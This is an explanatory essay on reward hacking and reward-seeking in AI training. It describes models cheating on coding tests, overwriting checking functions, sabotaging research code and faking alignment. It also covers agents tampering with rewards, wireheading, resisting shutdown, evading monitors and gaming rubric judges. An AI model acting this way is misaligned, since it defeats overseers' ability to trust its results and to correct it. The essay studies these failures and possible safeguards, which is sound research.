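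Højmark and colleagues describe similar observations by Anthropic of its own models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the representation was helping it score well. But such a representation could also help a model that only aimed to do the task well, and this again doesn't show that the score was the aim.

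### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

A 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues tested whether learning to cheat on coding tasks changes a model's behaviour elsewhere, which should not happen if the model learns only a trick. The researchers gave a model knowledge of ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in settings unrelated to passing tests. It cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' goals and tried to sabotage research code.

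This is strong evidence that the cheating was not an isolated trick, but it is ambiguous about reward-seeking. A model that cared only about its score would have no reason to help a malicious user without being rewarded for it. The wider misconduct fits better with a change in the model's general character, as though it had inferred from its own cheating that it was the kind of system that breaks rules. Højmark and colleagues instead think the models came to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from the task. Both changes could happen in the same model.

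In *inoculation prompting*, developers tell the model during training that cheating on these tasks is acceptable. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct largely disappeared. The actions and rewards were of the same kind with and without this prompting, so actions and rewards alone can't explain the difference.

Turner's mechanism offers an explanation, because reward strengthens whatever went on in the network during a successful attempt. Rewarding a successful cheat therefore also strengthens disobedience if the instructions forbid cheating, but not if they permit it. However, a model that learns to cheat with permission still becomes good at cheating, and Højmark and colleagues cite later work in which inoculation still led to undesirable behaviour.

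Another experiment tests whether different hacks share a common basis. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) used a monitor to detect some of a model's hacks during training. The researchers confined what the model learned from those hacks to a separate set of parameters, which they then deleted. Deleting the parameters could also prevent hacks that the monitor could not detect. If each hack were a separate trick, removing the detected ones should have left the others in place. The common basis could be either a general skill at hacking or an aim. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors.

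### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

The tendency to pursue the reward itself varies between models and training runs in these experiments, which raises the question of what determines it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. A trait might be a model's habit of checking its work or reasoning about the grader.

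One can work out a very simple case of such selection by hand. Suppose each round of training multiplies the probability of every possible attempt by e^(η × reward) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, with a small η. If a share p of attempts has some trait, then in one round

change in p ≈ η × p × (1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it).

With η = 0.1 and a reward difference of 0.5, a trait found in 1% of attempts gains only 0.05 percentage points, while one found in half of attempts gains 1.25. A rare trait can therefore spread for a long time before anyone notices it. Under the formula, a trait can also spread without causing higher reward. If longer attempts score better and also mention the grader more often, mentions of the grader will spread even if they contribute nothing to the score. A rise in such mentions is therefore weak evidence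 that a model has come to aim at the score.

Apollo's framework predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. For illustration, suppose a run has 20 rounds, and each round doubles the weight of every successful strategy relative to failed attempts, which have a weight of 1. A trick that works in only one environment starts with a weight of 0.01, while reward-seeking, which works in all of them, starts at one millionth.

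| Environments | Rounds in each | Final weight of each trick | Final weight of reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10,486 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.32 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.04 | 1.05 |

With one environment, the trick ends up 10,000 times as common as reward-seeking. With ten environments, reward-seeking is about 26 times as common as the trick, because reward-seeking gains from every round while each trick gains from only two. This assumes what the model learns in one environment carries over fully to the others.

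An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can start out extremely rare and still dominate if training is diverse enough. Each tenfold reduction in its starting probability multiplies the diversity required by a roughly constant factor.

But variety helps every general strategy, including an honest effort to do what users want. In the example above, an honest strategy that succeeds in every round would grow exactly as fast as reward-seeking, and whichever was more common at the start would stay ahead. Reward-seeking gains on honesty only where the reward is wrong. Suppose the scorer rejects honest work and accepts a hack in one round out of 20. Reward-seeking then doubles one extra time every 20 rounds. If honesty starts out 1,000 times as common, reward-seeking needs about 200 rounds to catch up. If the scorer is wrong only once in 100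 rounds, it needs about 1,000. Catching up takes longer when rewards are more accurate, or when the starting model is already inclined to do what users want.

Training could also favour general aims other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make a range of related motives plausible. For example, a model might aim to be the version that its developers keep and deploy. Such a model would behave much like a reward-seeker as long as high scores determine which version is kept, and a test that changes only its beliefs about the grader could miss the difference.

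A model's motive also affects how dangerous it is. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* points out that a model that cares only about the reward for its current actions generally shares no goal with other copies of itself, and that developers would need few resources to satisfy many such models. It considers these models more likely to arise than models that scheme towards a long-term goal, and easier to defend against at first. It still expects them to pose an enormous risk of loss of control if they become far more capable than people, because a human-run grader would then be a weak check on them.

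## The argument for grounding the final signal, and the objections

A model that pursues its reward does harm where the reward departs from the target. One proposed remedy is to take the final reward from the target itself. The argument for it has four steps:

1. Gaming requires an action that raises the signal without a matching gain in the target.
2. A stand-in for the target, such as a reward model, makes such actions available, because it gives some bad outputs high scores.
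3. A signal that the target itself produces offers no such actions, because only a gain in the target can raise it.
4. Training corrects the proxies a system uses along the way when they lead to a low final reward, but nothing corrects the final reward.

If this is right, developers can use proxies as intermediate scores, provided that the final signal is not one.

### Won games and checked proofs

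The argument works best for games. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, can't calculate to the end of most games, so it relies on a proxy, a network's estimate of who is winning. If the network overrates queens, the program turns down queen sacrifices that would have won, and training on results worse than the network predicted lowers the estimate. The program gains nothing from reaching overrated positions, because only the result of the game counts. According to Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), AlphaZero discovered fundamentally new strategies that changed how people play. A reward model trained on the opinions of earlier grandmasters would probably have penalized some of those strategies.

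A formal proof is similar, because it is written in a language so exact that a program can check every step against the rules of logic. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started from about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated 100 million more using such a checker. If the system chooses poor steps to try, it wastes time, but the checker still rejects an invalid proof, however persuasive it looks.

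Putting a reward model after a grounded check undoes the check's protection. Suppose developers want proofs that are also enlightening to read. They give 1 point for a valid proof and add a reward model's score for clarity, from 0 to 2. An invalid proof with a clarity score of 1.8 now beats a valid one that scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The checker is as accurate as before, but its result no longer determines which attempt training favours. The developers could protect validity by multiplying the two scores instead, so that an invalid proof always gets zero. But clarity would still depend on the reward model's score alone, and training would favour valid proofs that only seem clear.

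Even a perfect final signal corrects an intermediate proxy only if the system sometimes takes actions that score worse on the proxy. A chess program that never tried a queen sacrifice would never get a result showing that it had overrated the queen. Developers therefore make such programs try some moves that look worse.

### Silver and Sutton's proposal

Silver, who worked on AlphaZero, and Sutton, who helped found modern reinforcement learning, want to extend the approach from games to the world at large. They criticise rewards based on *prejudgement*, in which an expert rates a piece of advice or a proposed experiment before anyone knows how it turns out. They object mainly because prejudgement limits the agent's performance, rather than because the agent might game the ratings. An agent trained this way can't discover strategies better than the rater can appreciate.

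"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes grounded rewards. A health assistant could earn reward from the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, a language tutor from exam results, and an agent working on global warming from measured carbon dioxide levels. The paper also suggests that an agent looking for a stronger material could earn its reward from a materials simulator. This example fits poorly because a simulator predicts strength rather than measuring it, so the agent might find a material that is strong only in the simulation.

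An agent that maximised one such signal would be of little use to people who want different things. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest a reward function that adapts to each user. A neural network would take the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and output a single number. If the user asks to get fitter, the number might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps. If the user then says they are dissatisfied, the network would change how it selects and combines the signals. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation at two levels, with user feedback as the top-level goal and measured signals below it, so a small amount of human feedback could direct a large amount of learning.

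In this design, heart rate and step count are intermediate proxies, because the user's feedback is the final signal and can overrule any formula built from them. So even with an accurate heart-rate monitor, the argument for grounding holds only if the feedback is continuous with what the user wants.

### Events, formal checks and people's own reports

Silver and Sutton give examples of several kinds of ground, including events in the world, such as a fall in carbon dioxide levels. An event is a good ground if it is all that people want, but they often want other things too. For instance, an agent could lower carbon dioxide levels by shutting down industry.

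A formal check, like the one AlphaProof relied on, is more reliable but covers less. It can establish that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant or that the theorem was worth proving.

The remaining candidate is the experience or later judgement of the person affected. Silver and Sutton say that grounded rewards can come from people, who might report whether a cake was tasty, how tired they were after exercise or how much a headache hurt. They expect such reports to lead to better help than an expert's advance judgement of the recipe, exercise programme or treatment. This seems right as far as it goes, because someone who has eaten the cake knows whether it was tasty, which the expert has to predict. With a headache, the pain the person reports is also what the treatment is meant to relieve.

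However, the learner receives only the user's report of an experience, which may be inaccurate, as when a polite guest praises a bad cake. A user's experience in the moment can also conflict with their later judgement. Someone might enjoy every evening with a flattering chatbot but regret the year as a whole. Developers who ground the reward in "the user's experience" therefore still have to decide when to ask users about it.

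### Byrnes's objections

Steven Byrnes, who researches the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, argues that the proposal would fail badly with a sufficiently capable agent. Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, goes through Silver and Sutton's own examples:

- An agent rewarded for the steps on a wearable tracker could take the tracker and attach it to a paint shaker.
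- An agent rewarded for sleep could drug the user.
- An agent rewarded for fitness could force the user to exercise endlessly and prevent anyone from switching it off.
- An agent rewarded for a Spanish exam result in five years' time could bribe or threaten the examiner, after first earning or stealing as much money as possible in case it proved useful.
- An agent rewarded for positive feedback could force the user to give it.

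These cases call for different remedies. Shaking the tracker raises the count without any steps, so a better sensor would help. Forced exercise produces real steps and perhaps real fitness. The measurement is accurate, but the reward omits the user's wish to remain free, and no improvement to the sensor would fix that omission.

Byrnes expects Silver and Sutton to answer that their reward function adapts. He imagines this as adjusting the weights on 100 measured quantities, such as body mass index or company profits, in response to "good" and "bad" buttons. He calls the set of options a "100-dimensional snake pit" because, he argues, a clever method of choosing weights doesn't help if every possible set would lead a powerful agent to behave dangerously.

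This is convincing if the agent fully optimises each reward function before the next change, but less so if the changes come quickly. A driver can get a car home by continually adjusting the steering wheel, even though no fixed position of the wheel would get it there. In the theory of incomplete proxies, too, repeated updates can work if the system moves only a short distance between them. But people must keep control of the updates, and Byrnes's deeper objection is that they would lose it.

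Developers now fix a misbehaving agent by switching it off, changing the reward or the training environment, and trying again. Byrnes agrees that this works and expects it to keep working for some time. But he argues that it will stop working once an agent can plan around its developers' intervention as it would around any other obstacle, for example by hiding its aims or copying itself elsewhere.

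Byrnes also challenges the idea that the final signal always corrects intermediate proxies. Many agents choose plans with a learned estimate of future reward, and the actual reward corrects that estimate only after the agent has carried out the plan. That is too late if the plan was to escape or to edit the reward function. His human example is an addictive drug. A person's reward system would register the drug as good, but many people avoid it because they expect to dislike the result. Some alcoholics even take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which in effect edits their reward to fit their own view of what is good. This is admirable in a person, but in an AI system it would mean that the final signal had failed to correct an intermediate proxy.

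### Silver and Sutton's answers

Silver and Sutton had already addressed part of this in their paper, and Sutton later debated the essay with Byrnes on X. They argue in the paper that trial and error can often correct a misaligned reward function step by step. If a system told to make paperclips began to use up the Earth's resources, signs of human concern could change its reward before it went too far. They compare this to people who set goals for one another and revise them when somebody games the system, and they concede "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They add that learning from physical experience may slow AI self-improvement because it takes time, as even an AI-designed drug needs real trials. But they accept that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene.

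In a podcast interview that Byrnes quotes, Silver suggests that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would respond to people's distress and change course. He also says, "I don't want to claim that we have the answers". Byrnes replies that signs of distress are measurements too, and an agent could suppress them.

The dispute therefore depends largely on timing. Correction by feedback works if people notice a problem while the agent still lets them fix it, and neither side shows how long it will do so. Byrnes's forecast is limited to agents whose behaviour comes almost entirely from reinforcement learning. He thinks language models get much of their kindness from human text, although he sees worrying signs as reinforcement learning plays a larger part in their training.

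The two sides may also want different things. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued in 2023 that granting advanced AI agents autonomy may one day be desirable, and even necessary. Someone with that view may worry less about imperfect control than Byrnes does.

### The measurement between outcome and learner

Byrnes's tracker and exam illustrate a general problem. The learner observes an outcome only through a measurement, as with the bookkeeper's late fees, and a capable agent may be able to interfere with that measurement. This applies even to chess. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contrasts an agent that values a won position, which tries to reach one on the board, with an agent that values reward, which tries to make its sensors report the maximum. The two behave alike only while winning is the easiest way to affect the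 sensors. Games can also contain unexpected routes to the score, such as a bug in some versions of a Super Mario game that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of *reward tampering*. In the first, an agent changes the program that calculates its reward or interferes with the feedback that trains that program. In the second, it gives the program false information, as a self-driving car would if it exploited a GPS bug to appear to be at its destination.

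They illustrate the former with a version of the Rocks & Diamonds game in which the reward function starts out wrong and pays for rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on special tiles that switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between +1 and −1. The best strategy depends on how the agent evaluates its plans:

| How the agent evaluates a plan | What it does |
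|---|---|
| By the reward it will actually receive | Makes both rocks and diamonds pay, then collects both |
| By its current reward function, allowing for the effect of later changes on its own behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By its current reward function, as if that function would never change | Accepts the user's correction and collects diamonds |
| By the reward the user intended, with the correction as evidence | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

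The agent in the second row has no incentive to forge its reward, but it protects a mistaken goal from correction. The agent in the third row avoids both problems because it plans without considering that its reward function might change. This result holds only if the reward function affects the world solely through the agent's actions. If other parties could inspect the function, for example, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent would cooperate.

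False information needs a separate solution. In another version of the game, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, and the reward program counts them as real. Everitt and colleagues discuss calculating the reward from the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds are, instead of from the camera image. An agent that has taped a picture to its lens has no reason to believe that a diamond has moved. This works only if the reward program interprets the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent's observations sometimes show where the diamonds really are.

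These results describe agents that plan to maximise some objective, which trained models may not do. They also do not show how to write a good reward function. Still, Everitt and colleagues have a good reason for wanting to remove the incentive to tamper. They doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process will keep working as agents become more capable. The agents that looked for ways to deceive the ExploitGym scorer give that doubt some support.

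### The message and what it refers to

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that the problem lies in the evidence an agent has about its goal. When people send a high reward to indicate that the world is satisfactory, the agent may conclude that they were satisfied because the reward was sent, and no observation can refute this.

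Suppose the bookkeeper presses a green button whenever her software works well, and each press sends the assistant a reward of 1. Two hypotheses fit everything the assistant has seen: working software produces reward, or button presses do. It can separate them by pressing the button itself. Say that it gives the button hypothesis a probability of 10%, that honest work earns 0.5 a day on average, and that the assistant plans T days ahead. If the button hypothesis is right, the assistant can earn an extra 0.5 every day. If it is wrong, the assistant expects to lose one day's earnings. The expected gain from trying is

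0.1 × 0.5 × T − 0.9 × 0.5.

The expected gain from the experiment over 1,000 days is about 49.6, so the assistant tries it, and the reward arrives because the button really does send it. If the assistant plans only two days ahead, the expected gain is −0.35, and it carries on working. Short planning horizons therefore help, and Cohen and colleagues list them among the possible remedies. Byrnes points out that they also prevent the agent from making the long-term plans that Silver and Sutton want from it.

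The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarises the argument's conclusion that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave them none for growing food. This conclusion requires several assumptions. The agent must form hypotheses about its reward at least as well as a person could, and plan rationally under uncertainty. It must have no strong built-in bias towards the intended hypothesis. It must also be able to test its hypotheses without giving up much reward, intervene in how the reward is provided, and defeat people who try to stop it.

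Critics accept that an advanced agent would think of the button hypothesis but deny that it would have to act on it. A monk may realise that a narcotic would feel better than any meditation and still refuse it, because the drug would change what he cares about. Defenders of the argument reply that an agent placed in an unfamiliar video game can only do well by working out what produces reward, so a generally successful agent must be pursuing reward. But people who learn a new game also watch the score, and many don't want points they got by cheating. This repeats the dispute over Turner's argument, and the o3 experiments don't settle it for agents in general.

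The assumption about bias matters most for grounding. An agent that has only encountered chess positions can explain all its rewards by the rules of chess. It could also explain them by a computer and the memory cell that stores the result, but that idea is far more complicated for an agent that knows nothing about computers, so the agent may never consider it. An assistant that works with software, by contrast, already knows about computers, test programs and log files. The clean cases may therefore be clean partly because their agents know so little about the outside world.

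### The signal as evidence

A rival approach keeps the flawed signal but has the system treat it as evidence about the target instead of something to maximise. *Superintelligence 21* compares this to wanting to help a friend without knowing what she needs, and so acting on a best guess while trying to learn more.

Daniel Dewey proposed a version called value learning in 2011. *Value learning*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong, explains that he rejected plain reinforcement learning because maximising a reward can diverge from maximising what people value. In his scheme, the agent assigns probabilities to many possible *utility functions*, each of which says how good every outcome would be. The agent updates these probabilities as it observes and acts. *Value learners & wireheading* describes how it chooses an action. In symbols, it maximises

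the sum over futures of P(future | action) × the sum over U of P(U | future) × U(future),

where U is a possible utility function.

Suppose the assistant thinks the bookkeeper is equally likely to need a fee calculator or a reminder system. It can show her a trial calculator. She will press the green button with 90% probability if she needs a calculator and 20% probability if she needs reminders.

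- If she presses it, the probability that she needs a calculator rises to 0.45/0.55, or 82%.
- If she doesn't, the probability that she needs reminders rises to 0.40/0.45, or 89%.
- Asking her first therefore raises the assistant's chance of building the right thing from 50% to 45% + 40% = 85%.
- If the assistant presses the button itself, the press would have happened whatever she needed. It reveals nothing, and the chance stays at 50%.

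So the value learner gains nothing by forging the signal and has a reason to consult her. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves a related general result, that learning about one's own values never has negative expected value for a rational agent, just as information about the world never does. This supports treating an objective as provisional, though it doesn't guarantee that an AI system will correctly interpret evidence about somebody else's values.

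The main objection is that value learning needs a definition of what it is supposed to learn. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala argues that no satisfactory definition of human values exists and that the standard concept of preference is insufficient. Drawing on reinforcement learning, emotion research and moral psychology, he proposes that human values are mental representations that encode the brain's estimate of future reward. Whichever definition developers choose, they must also specify how evidence bears on it. In the example, they did this with the figures of 90% and 20%. If they had applied those figures to every button press, regardless of who made it, the assistant could have pressed the button itself and become 82% confident that she needed a calculator.

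A value learner may also try to influence what it learns. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, warns that an agent's present values can affect how willing it is to learn new ones and whether it manipulates the process. For example, an assistant that currently favours calculators might ask the bookkeeper leading questions. Armstrong shows that the problem is fully solvable for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, but adds that nobody yet knew how to build general agents of this kind.

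In *assistance games*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a machine are both players and share the same reward. Only the person knows what the reward is, so the machine has to learn it from what the person does. Everitt and colleagues show that, under assumptions like those above, the machine's only incentive to influence the data the person provides is to make them more informative. This is usually welcome, but it could also lead the machine to interrogate the person by force.

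The main weakness of assistance games is the model of human behaviour. A common choice is the Bradley–Terry formula, extended to more than two options. This formula doesn't describe a user who praises the machine because the machine has threatened her, so the machine would take her praise as a sign of satisfaction. Data can't correct the model, because the machine never observes the true reward. The machine may also ignore a genuine correction from the user if the model treats it as uninformative.

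Everitt and colleagues describe an alternative that doesn't require a model of this kind. The agent estimates which reward function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as going to the user and staying there. Manipulating the user then achieves nothing, because it doesn't change what she would have chosen under that policy. But the agent may ignore a real correction that she would not have made under that policy.

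Treating the signal as evidence therefore removes much of the incentive to forge it, but the rule for interpreting the evidence becomes the weak point. A wrong rule that nothing corrects does the same kind of damage as a bad final reward.

### Targets for which the argument holds

The claim that only a gain in the target can raise a signal the target produces is true by definition. The argument fails in practice when developers assume that a measured outcome is such a signal. To be one, the outcome must include everything people want from the task, and nothing but the outcome may affect the measurement. How nearly a signal meets these conditions varies with the target:

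| Target | Final signal | How the signal can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Winning a simulated game | The result under the rules | A bug in the game |
| Proving a given formal statement | The checker's verdict | A bug in the checker |
| Answering a mathematician's question | The checker's verdict | A formal statement that misses the point |
| A stronger alloy | A test that breaks a sample | Access to the test equipment, or flaws such as rust that the test misses |
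| Relief from a headache | The patient's report | Pressure on the patient, or side effects that appear later |
| A good life over decades | The person's later judgement | Influence over the person, or a verdict too late to act on |

The assumption that training corrects intermediate proxies also holds best near the top of the table. A chess program can lose a million games without harm and learn from each one. A health assistant can't learn from its mistakes in the same way because each user has only one life, though it might learn from other users.

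For the bookkeeper's software, the final signal could plausibly be grounded in her verdict after she has used it to send real invoices for a month. Her verdict would reflect the problems with foreign currencies and missing reminders that the six sample invoices didn't reveal, but not a leak of customer data that nobody had reported. Training compares very many attempts, and developers couldn't wait a month for her opinion of each, so they would probably train a model to predict it. If that prediction determined the reward, the final signal would again be a proxy.

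## Experiments with checked answers and measured outcomes

Developers can rarely wait a month for a bookkeeper's verdict, but they can use signals that are closer to that verdict than a general reward model's score. Experiments with rubrics, test suites, proof checkers and reported outcomes give some idea of how much models still game a signal as it gets closer to the target.

### Rubrics

A *rubric* is a checklist of weighted criteria for a single request. An AI judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is those criteria's share of the total weight. Rubrics allow reinforcement learning on questions without an answer key, such as requests for medical advice.

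A rubric reward can go wrong because the judge credits criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or because the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two problems separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and science questions, with either a cheap judge or a more accurate and expensive one. A panel of three frontier models graded the same answers but didn't affect training. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected.

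| Judge | Agreement with the panel | Rejected credits, medical | Rejected credits, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76–83% | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the model's new credits were undeserved. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern. The better judge gave about a seventh as many undeserved credits, but its mistakes were of the same kinds, in nearly the same proportions. Both judges accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited claims that the answers never made, and mistook related ideas for the required ones.

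Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without consulting a panel. They put the rubric in the model's instructions, collected its answers, and measured how likely the same model was to give those answers without the rubric. This probability rises as the model learns to answer as if it had the rubric. Within each run, it correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 or higher and peaked within 100 steps of them. With the weak judge, the training score kept rising almost to the end, so it didn't show when to stop.

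A stronger judge did not make up for what the rubric omitted. After the model's medical training with the strong judge, panel members preferred its answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

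The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% depended on whether the answer was true or avoided a fault. The facts a good answer should contain are fairly easy to list, but listing every way an answer could mislead is hard. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, each setting had only one training run, and the judges without a rubric were also AI models. The trained model kept improving on HealthBench, a medical benchmark written by physicians. However, HealthBench also uses rubrics, with 76% of the weight on inclusion, so it could easily miss the same decline.

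Adding up rubric points can also favour an answer that omits the most important advice. Suppose a rubric for chest pain gives 10 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance and 3 points for each of eight other pieces of advice. An answer with the ambulance and two other items scores 16, while an answer with six other items and no ambulance scores 18. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports this kind of failure in clinical training. The trained model met more of the rubric's criteria than the untrained model, but its answers were less appropriate when judged by physicians' criteria that training had not used. In one answer, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. Grouping the same criteria, so that an answer had to meet all those in a group, recovered a third of the loss, while shortening the answers recovered almost none.

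*Rubric Dropout* proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that a fixed template earns points less reliably. This can make a rubric harder to exploit, but it can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions. Flattery, self-praise and padding are harder to detect than a tampered test. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed that plants known biases in the judge, which lets researchers study how each bias leads to hacking and try out automatic detectors.

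Another option is to judge what a product does instead of how it looks. The Qwen Team tried this for web pages in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). When the judge received only source code and screenshots, models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. The team then had a program click, scroll and fill in forms in a real browser, and gave the judge recordings of the results. Output length stayed stable and test scores were higher.

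### Test suites

*Steering RL Training* describes an experiment in which a small model, Qwen3-4B, discovered how to cheat on tests without any hint that cheating was possible. The researchers rewarded it for solving programming problems. The prompt named the function that would check each solution but didn't mention that the model's own code could replace that function. Before training, the model cheated or tried to in 0.09% of attempts. Cheating became the dominant behaviour within about 80 to 100 training steps in every run, and afterwards the model cheated on 79% of evaluation problems. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but replaced the checking function anyway. The evaluation used different names for the function, so the model had learned to do more than repeat a memorised line.

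The researchers then tried two ways of using a monitor that flags cheating. They either penalized flagged attempts or excluded them from the training update. With a perfect monitor, the penalty reduced cheating to about 0% and exclusion reduced it to 0.9%. Both models solved more problems than one trained without the loophole, which the researchers hadn't expected.

Exclusion is weaker because it removes the reward for cheating without making cheating worse than an honest failure. It also doesn't discourage related habits. A correct solution that needlessly replaces the checking function still earns full reward, and such solutions kept becoming more common even when the monitor caught every actual cheat.

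Imperfect monitors often worked, but unreliably. An AI judge that was right about half the time still prevented widespread cheating when its flags led to a penalty, because it caught 85–95% of the cheating. When flagged attempts were excluded instead of penalized, two of three runs with this judge ended in widespread cheating. But false alarms meant that penalties also punished honest work, so models trained with penalties solved slightly fewer problems at the same monitor accuracy.

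A penalty can also be too small. Suppose a successful cheat earns a reward of 1, the penalty is 1 and the monitor catches 90% of cheats. Cheating earns 0.1 on average. If the problems are so hard that honest attempts succeed only 5% of the time, they earn 0.05 on average, and training still favours cheating. A penalty of 2 lowers the average for cheating to −0.8. This calculation leaves out false alarms, which also reduce the average reward for honest attempts.

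Training against a monitor can teach a model to evade it. In runs where cheating emerged, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from start to end. In one run, the model's answers became unusually long, and the AI judge was less accurate on long answers. There were too few such runs to show that evasion caused the drop.

Tests can also mislead when nobody tampers with them. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, ranging from a data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests combined the same features, as a real user would, without adding any requirements. Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but results on the hidden tests varied widely.

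In one run on a database task, a program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. It could join two tables and group rows, but it couldn't group the rows of a joined table. In a more blatant case, an agent that was supposed to build a compiler stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a table and looked them up. Its program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The same search had already produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search program kept the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

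The gap between scores on visible and hidden tests tended to grow with the size of the task. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated the gap. Adding visible tests that combined features reduced the gap from 35 to 9 points on the database task but increased it by 25 points on the compiler task.

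Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is broader than the usual meaning. Deliberate exploits were rare. Most failures came from programs whose parts didn't work together, and some of the agents that wrote them may have been unable to do better. The gap matters to a developer who relies on the visible tests, whatever the cause, because it measures how much those tests overstate the program's quality.

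### Verifiers that need rebuilding

*The Verification Horizon* argues that "no fixed reward function can remain effective" as models improve. It says a verifier must be cheap enough for training, reflect what the user wants, and resist gaming. Existing verifiers usually meet only two of these requirements. Unit tests are cheap and fairly hard to game but cover little of what the user wants. AI judges cover more but are easier to exploit, and human experts are too expensive to grade every attempt.

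The Qwen Team had already closed several known loopholes in its coding tasks, for example by removing later versions of each project that contained the repair. After that, 60% of all attempts passed, compared with 41% of those that tampered with the test system and 72% of those that found an existing solution elsewhere. The fixes had made the known loopholes ineffective, but searching for an existing solution still helped the agent pass.

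The team therefore added a monitor that examined each agent's commands, file access and network use, and penalised suspicious patterns. Periodically during training, an AI reviewer looked through recent attempts for new shortcuts and added them to the monitor's list. The table shows averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, no flag | 40.22% | 60.53% |
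| Passed the tests, flagged | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests, total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

Honest solutions increased greatly with the monitor, although the total alone would make the model look worse. But the same monitor both penalised cheating and measured it, so a shortcut it doesn't detect counts as an honest pass. The true rate of cheating could therefore be well above 0.56%.

In an online discussion of *The Verification Horizon*, someone who appears to be one of its authors adds that each exploit is useful because it reveals something users wanted that nobody had managed to specify. This is a good reason to study exploits, but it applies only to those that somebody notices. The general claim about fixed rewards is too strong, because the rules for winning at chess have remained a good reward even though programs now play far better than people. The claim is more plausible for software,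 where tests cover only part of what users want.

### Proof checkers

The Qwen Team also supports its argument with Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program does what it should. A proof checker avoids this limit because the system must supply a proof, which the checker only has to verify. However, true claims receive no reward until the system finds a proof.

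A formal statement can still differ from what a mathematician meant by it. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena Project, a blog about the proof checker Lean, explains the difference. The post was prompted by OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, around 45% of which came with Lean code. OpenAI later withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

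Xena gives a mistaken version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The obvious way to write this in Lean uses the natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, so the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as meaningful but would reject any proof of it.

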